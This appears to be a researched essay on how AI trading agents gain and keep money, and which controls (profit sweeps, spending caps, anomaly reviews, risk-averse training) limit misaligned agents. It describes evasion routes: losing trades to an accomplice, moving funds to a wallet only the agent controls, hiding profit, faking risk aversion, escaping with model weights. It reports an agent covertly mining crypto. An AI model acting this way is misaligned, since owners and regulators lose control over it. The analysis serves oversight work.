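Robinhood's announcements and support pages mention no maximum balance. Customers choose how much to deposit, and profit stays in the account until they withdraw it. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time. This doesn't cap the total, since an agent limited to $5,000 a trade could still invest $100,000 in a day by making 20 trades.

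The agent apparently can't withdraw money. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools from an early version of the service. They let an agent look up accounts and prices and place or cancel stock orders, but none moves money out. Robinhood has since added options and crypto, but agents still can't transfer, stake or lend crypto, according to the comparison site Finder.

Even if withdrawals are banned, an agent can move money out of the account by deliberately losing it in a trade with an accomplice. If it paid the accomplice $500 for an option worth $100, $400 of value would leave the account. Prearranged trades like this are illegal, and the owner would see a notification, but the trade might look like an ordinary bad one.

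The sums so far are small. Finder reports that about 200,000 customers have agentic accounts and have traded more than $1.6 billion in total, an average of about $8,000 per customer. The Information found that most customers were experimenting with the accounts and some seemed to use their agents mainly for research.

### A credit card with a fixed limit

On the same day, Robinhood launched its *Agentic Credit Card*, which lets agents make purchases under stricter controls. The customer must either approve each purchase or set a monthly spending limit. If the limit is $500, the agent can spend at most $6,000 a year on the card, even if the customer's trading account grows to $10 million.

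The card has a fixed limit, which profit doesn't raise. It also applies to spending, which may matter more than the size of the account. A misaligned agent would have to pay to rent computers or hire people, so a large trading balance it couldn't spend would be of little use. But the customer can raise the limit in the app, and an agent that makes money gives the customer a reason to trust it with more.

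### Why an owner might leave the agent running

An owner can disconnect an agent with one tap, but disconnecting a profitable one means giving up its profits. If a $50,000 account earns 2% a month, stopping the agent costs the owner $1,000 in the first month. An owner who only vaguely suspects misalignment may decide to wait, and the cost of stopping rises as the account grows.

The owner may also bear only part of the harm. Suppose an agent earns $50,000 a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of damage. If the owner would lose only the $200,000 in the account, their expected loss is $2,000 a year, so they can still expect to profit from keeping the agent. But the total expected damage is $100,000 a year, twice what the agent earns.

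Making owners pay for all the damage their agents cause would help, but an owner with $1 million can't pay $10 million. Robinhood tells customers that they bear all the risk of their agents' trades, but Roberts notes that it is unclear who would be legally liable if something went wrong. Finder reports that a group of House Democrats wrote to the SEC in June 2026 to ask how it oversees agentic trading.

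Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* states that the broker does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the outside agents that customers connect. Robinhood's support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did, but they do so to resolve disputes, and a customer who is making money is unlikely to start one.

Success may also lead owners to supervise less, since an owner who has approved a hundred good trades in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. In September 2026, Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its own app, which ask for approval before each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. It also plans "Loops", standing instructions that an agent carries out around the clock. Agents were already using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day for more than 150,000 customers, though probably mostly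 for price checks and other research.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that handle money, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. An advisory agent only makes recommendations. A supervised agent carries out approved types of transaction within strict limits. A delegated agent acts within broad policies that people review periodically, and a fully autonomous agent has only high-level goals and constraints. An owner can move an agent through most of this range by changing a few settings, without anyone retesting it.

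Similarly, hedge funds that divide their capital among many traders commonly give more to those who make money and less to those who lose it. But a trader's profit belongs to the firm, and the trader's allocation grows only if a manager raises it. If a trader with an allocation of $100 million earns $10 million, the allocation can stay at $100 million. In an agentic account, by contrast, the agent can trade with its profits unless the owner steps in. If a $100,000 account earns $10,000, the agent then has $110,000 to trade with.

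### Sweeping out profits at $100,000

A profit sweep would make an agentic account work more like a trader's allocation. At the end of each month, the broker would move everything above a set amount to an account the agent can't use.

In the earlier example, an account starts with $100,000, holds leverage at 2 and earns 1% a month on its exposure, with no interest. With a sweep at $100,000, the account makes $2,000 every month and pays it all to the owner. The table compares the results after twelve years. In the last row, the owner invests the swept money elsewhere at 0.5% a month.

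| Policy | Money the agent controls | Money outside its control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sweep | $1,732,000 | $0 | $1,732,000 |
| Sweep, owner holds cash | $100,000 | $288,000 | $388,000 |
| Sweep, owner invests | $100,000 | $420,000 | $520,000 |

The sweep reduces the money under the agent's control by 94%. It also costs the owner about $1.2 million, even if the owner invests the swept money. The cost is high because the example assumes the agent reliably makes money, which is when the owner will least want a sweep.

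Some owners would lose much less growth by sweeping out profits. If a strategy has reached its capacity, the owner may as well take out the extra money, as Renaissance did with Medallion. A sweep also protects the owner against later losses. After 50 months, the owner in the example has received $100,000, the whole original stake, and keeps it even if the agent then loses everything in the account. Since most AI agents have lost money trading, that protection could be worth more than the lost growth.

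A sweep requires cash, so an agent whose profit is in stocks must sell something. The sale can trigger tax earlier than the owner would have chosen. An agent could also try to hide profit by holding assets that are hard to value, so the rule works best in accounts limited to heavily traded securities.

The main weakness of a sweep is that it covers only one account. An agent with ten accounts at different brokers could keep $1 million, and copies of the same model could together control far more. If each of Robinhood's 200,000 agentic customers had a full $100,000 account, the total would be $20 billion. In a demonstration that Roberts describes, customers could choose among only three models, so one model might trade a large share of that money.

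This would matter only if the copies acted together or shared the same flaw. Only someone who can see many accounts could limit the total. A broker can add up the accounts on its own platform. The company that runs the model could add up accounts across brokers if it knew which of its users were trading, but nobody can do this when owners run a freely available model on their own computers.

### Other limits on gains

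A maximum balance is a simpler version of the same idea. If the balance exceeded $100,000, for example, the broker would let the agent sell but not buy until the owner withdrew the excess or raised the maximum. The money would stay in the account, so the owner would lose less through forced withdrawals, but the agent would still have some control over it.

An owner could also require approval for each new use of money. An agent with permission to trade stocks would need a person's consent to trade options, lend money, rent computing power or set up a company. This would have stopped an agent like Claude Opus 5 from starting a wholesale business on its own in the vending simulation. People would review far fewer decisions than if they approved every trade, so they could give each one more attention. But a new use is hard to define. For example, an agent that buys shares in a company to influence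 its managers is still formally trading stocks.

A broker could also review accounts with unusually high profits. Suppose it expects a $100,000 account to earn 0.5% a month, with a standard deviation of 5%. It could investigate any account that earns more than 15.5%, or $15,500, in a month, which is three standard deviations above the average. If returns followed a normal distribution, about 1 account in 740 would exceed that threshold by luck each month. With 200,000 accounts, that is about 270 false alarms, few enough for the broker to check.

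This test would miss an account that makes 2% every month, because its monthly return is never more than 0.3 standard deviations above the expected return. Even if the broker added up the results over time, the account would take 100 months to reach three standard deviations. The broker could catch it sooner by using the account's own volatility. If that were only 1% a month, the same profits would reach three standard deviations after four months.

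A review also needs someone who is willing to act on it. An owner will probably be pleased to hear that profits are surprisingly high, so the broker or the AI company should do the review. The reviewer should check how the agent made the money and whether it has tried to gain access to more.

### Agents that hold their own wallets

All these limits depend on a broker that will carry out the owner's instructions. A crypto wallet may have no such intermediary. Whoever has the wallet's private key, a secret number that authorises payments, controls the money. Mao and colleagues describe OpenClaw, an open-source system for building agents, in which the language model can control the key directly.

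An owner who keeps a copy of the key can still withdraw the money. But the agent can create a new wallet, send the money there and keep the new key to itself. The owner then can't withdraw the money, and disconnecting the agent doesn't bring it back.

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that such access creates new kinds of harm. A bank can freeze an account or reverse a payment, and governments can order it to do so, but generally nobody can do either on a blockchain, which is a shared ledger kept by many computers. Wallets also carry no names, so investigators may not be able to tell who controls one, or whether the controller is a person or an AI.

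Marino and Juels point out that a misaligned agent could trade crypto in ordinary ways to pay for computing power, and that its trades might not stand out from anyone else's. Some developers also run agents on decentralised networks, where no single company can switch the agent off.

The table compares this arrangement with Robinhood's two products.

| | Agentic trading account | Agentic credit card | Wallet with a key only the agent holds |
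|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent invest? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can it pay other people? | Not directly | Yes, within the owner's settings | Yes |
| Does profit increase what it can use? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who can block the money? | The owner or the broker | The owner or the card issuer | Possibly nobody |

Recorded cases so far include more blunders by AI agents than large gains. One agent mistakenly sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. An attacker tricked another into sending $100,000. But an agent called Terminal of Truths promoted a joke cryptocurrency and raised the value of its holdings to more than $1 million. Researchers at Alibaba also found that an agent they were developing had, without being told to, opened hidden network connections to mine crypto (earn coins by doing computing work).

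Outsiders still have some control. Exchanges that convert crypto into ordinary money can check customers' identities and refuse to serve them. The issuers of some stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a fixed value such as one dollar, can freeze them in any wallet. Marino and Juels warn that an agent could avoid these controls by choosing lax exchanges or using services that hide where money came from. They also acknowledge that the harms would be milder because crypto is not fully independent.

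Someone can also stop the agent without taking its money. An agent that relies on a commercial model stops working if the AI company cuts off its access, and one that runs on rented computers stops if the provider shuts them off. The money would stay in the wallet, unspent. An agent that could copy itself to other computers and pay for them in crypto would be much harder to stop.

To keep control of agents, Marino and Juels suggest that researchers explore limits on how much crypto an agent can receive and spend, wallets that need a person's signature as well as the agent's, and human approval for unusual payments. They also warn that agents might learn to deceive people into approving payments without proper checks. These measures work best if developers build them in before the agent receives any money, because an agent that already has sole control of a wallet's key would have to agree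 to them.

### The case for letting AIs get rich

Some people think limits on gains could be a mistake. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that capable AIs could become rich lawfully, by selling their work and investing, and would then have little reason to steal. If an AI tried to seize power and failed, it would lose what it already had. Trade also usually takes fewer resources than conflict. AIs with property would benefit from stable laws too, partly because newer, more capable AIs might one day want to take their property. In this scenario, people would remain comfortable through their own investments and pensions, even if few employers needed their work.

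On this view, it is useful that margin rules don't cap wealth, because a misaligned AI then has a lawful way to pursue its goals. A profit sweep that takes everything above $100,000 removes that option, which gives the agent less reason to obey the law. An owner who uses a sweep should therefore also restrict the agent's ability to move money, rather than rely on its good behaviour.

Critics reply that an AI may obey the law only while it is weak, building up money and trust until it can break the law without punishment. An AI content to stay within the law could earn the same trading profits, so an investigator who looked only at the account couldn't tell the two apart.

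Critics also doubt that people would keep much bargaining power. If AIs did nearly all valuable work, people would have little to trade, and AIs might want the land and materials that people own. Barnett answers that AIs have different goals and wouldn't form a single bloc against people. But critics think AIs might find it easier to divide resources among themselves than to share them with people. Some add that if AIs ended up owning nearly everything, even legally, the result could be about as bad as a violent takeover.

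How well laws could adapt depends partly on how fast AIs gain wealth. Suppose AIs controlled 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew by 20% a year while everyone else's grew by 5%. They would control half after about 34 years. At 40% a year, it would take about 16. Both figures are probably too low, because returns fall as investors run out of good opportunities. A single account would usually take decades to become very large, even with an unusually good strategy, so the faster scenarios depend on many AIs gaining wealth at once.

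The critics have a stronger point about what the money can buy. A rich AI could pay for more copies of itself. At the price Barton and colleagues' tests imply, $1 million a year would pay for more than 200 agents running Claude Fable 5, each making one trading decision an hour. It could also hire staff and good lawyers. US companies can spend unlimited amounts on political advertising that they don't coordinate with candidates, so an AI that controlled a company could try to change the laws that restrain it.

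Barnett's proposal would also make confiscation harder. At present an owner can take money from an agent without going to court, because the agent has no right to it. The proposal works only if AIs can expect to keep what they earn, so owners would have to give up part of that power. If an AI later turned out to be dangerous, the government might have to prove a crime before taking its money.

### When a powerful AI would choose to trade

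*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) uses economic models to study when a misaligned AI would trade with people instead of robbing them. The AI in the models is far more capable than any human, wants resources and places no value on human welfare.

In the basic model, the AI first decides whether to buy a resource or steal it. If it steals, people decide whether to punish it, for example with a fine or a cap on its computing power. The AI gains most from unpunished theft, less from trade and least from punished theft. People will punish a theft only if punishing it leaves them better off than letting it pass.

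For example, suppose the AI gains 10 from trade and 15 from unpunished theft, and loses 20 if people punish it. If people lose 8 from a theft and 5 from punishing it, they will punish the AI. The AI expects this, so it trades. If they would instead lose 12 from punishing it, they will put up with the theft, and the AI steals.

The model also makes the critics' worry about wealth precise. An AI with more money can make punishing it more harmful, for example by employing thousands of people who would lose their jobs if the government closed its business. The AI could then steal safely, even though its goals hadn't changed.

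Deterrence also depends on the chance of detection. If the AI is caught with probability q, its average gain from theft is 15(1 − q) − 20q, or 15 − 35q. This is less than the 10 it would gain from trade only if q is above one in seven. Investigators might reach that rate for a brokerage account in the owner's name, but anonymous wallets would be harder. Punishment must also arrive in time. The Indian tribunal was still hearing Jane Street's appeal fifteen months after the regulator's order, and a fast-growing AI could change a great deal in that time.

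Thompson then considers what happens if people can't punish the AI. If they can move to a rival AI's territory, each AI has a reason to take less to keep them. If they can't leave, a patient AI still takes only part of what they produce, as a farsighted dictator might, because taking everything would reduce future output. If the AI has no long-term interest in people, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on, so the AI has to pay them in advance for anything more.

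The worst outcome therefore happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and it cares only about the near future. This makes catastrophe less certain than many writers on AI assume. But people become worse off at each step, and by the end they depend on the AI wanting something they make. If machines could produce everything more cheaply, people would gain nothing by threatening to stop work.

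### Training AIs to want less money

Developers could instead change how much an AI values wealth. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. Such an AI would choose a guaranteed $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it turned out to be misaligned, its developers could pay it small sums to cooperate.

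The proposal uses the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α measures its dislike of risk. Utility rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1. Suppose α is 0.01, and the AI believes it has a 50% chance of seizing unlimited resources if it rebels and a 51% chance of receiving a promised payment of x dollars if it cooperates. The AI prefers to cooperate if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than 0.50, which requires a payment of about $394. Spread over time, that is roughly 10 cents a day.

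An AI that valued every dollar equally would be much more expensive. With the same chance of success, it would demand more than half of everything it could seize. *Risk-Averse AIs* warns that an AI with that much money might soon be able to take the rest.

The same preferences would slow an AI's trading with its own money. With this utility function, an investor's best exposure doesn't depend on wealth. It equals the edge divided by the product of α and the square of volatility. For an edge of 8%, volatility of 20% and an α of 0.000001, the best exposure is $2 million, whether the AI has $10 million or $10 billion.

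The effect is much like a fixed limit on exposure, except that the limit comes from the AI's preferences instead of a rule. Not counting interest, an AI with $10 million would expect to earn $160,000 a year and would take more than 6,000 years to reach $1 billion. An investor who used the same strategy but sized positions by the Kelly criterion would take about 58 years.

The result applies only to money that the AI regards as its own. An agent trading for a customer could still grow the customer's account as fast as it could if that was its task. Owners would therefore lose little by using a risk-averse agent, but a customer's account could become very large.

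This approach depends on whether training can make AIs risk-averse. Developers can't set an AI's preferences exactly, and a misaligned AI might pretend to be risk-averse during tests. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that approximate risk aversion would be enough, because even an AI with an α of 0.000001 would accept about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, instead of rebelling. Developers could also pay AIs to reveal that they are misaligned. But the method fails if an AI is nearly certain that it could seize power, because no promise of payment would then be as reliable as rebellion. Training must also avoid making an AI so risk-averse that it steals small sums it is almost sure to get away with.

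### A rogue AI as valuable property

The researchers Mark Xu and Carl Shulman argue that a rogue AI, one outside its developers' control, could gain substantial resources because it embodies valuable intellectual property. A leading model costs a great deal to develop, but anyone who obtains the file of numbers that defines it can copy it almost for free. An AI that escaped with its own file would have something valuable to use or sell, even if it had no money. The argument is weaker for freely available models, because few people would pay for a model that anyone can download.

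A valuable asset at the start could save an AI many years of compounding. In the earlier example of an unusually strong edge, starting with $10 million instead of $10,000 cuts the time to reach $1 billion from 30 years to about 12 under a 2:1 leverage cap.

But the AI's value would give other people reasons to look for it. The developer would want to get it back or shut it down, and competitors or criminals might want to steal it. Anyone who rented it a computer might be able to copy it. The AI couldn't ask the police or a court for help without revealing itself. Large profits could also make it easier to detect, because an unknown trader with excellent results attracts attention.

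The AI would be easiest to capture early, while it has little money and depends on computers that other people control. Later it could buy its own hardware, pay for better security or operate through a company with human managers. An AI that earned modest amounts in many anonymous wallets might stay hidden long enough to do so.

Capture might not end the danger either. A developer would probably shut the AI down, but a thief who found it making $1 million a month might keep it running. The thief would have the same reason as any other account owner to ignore warning signs, and would be less likely to tell anyone about them.
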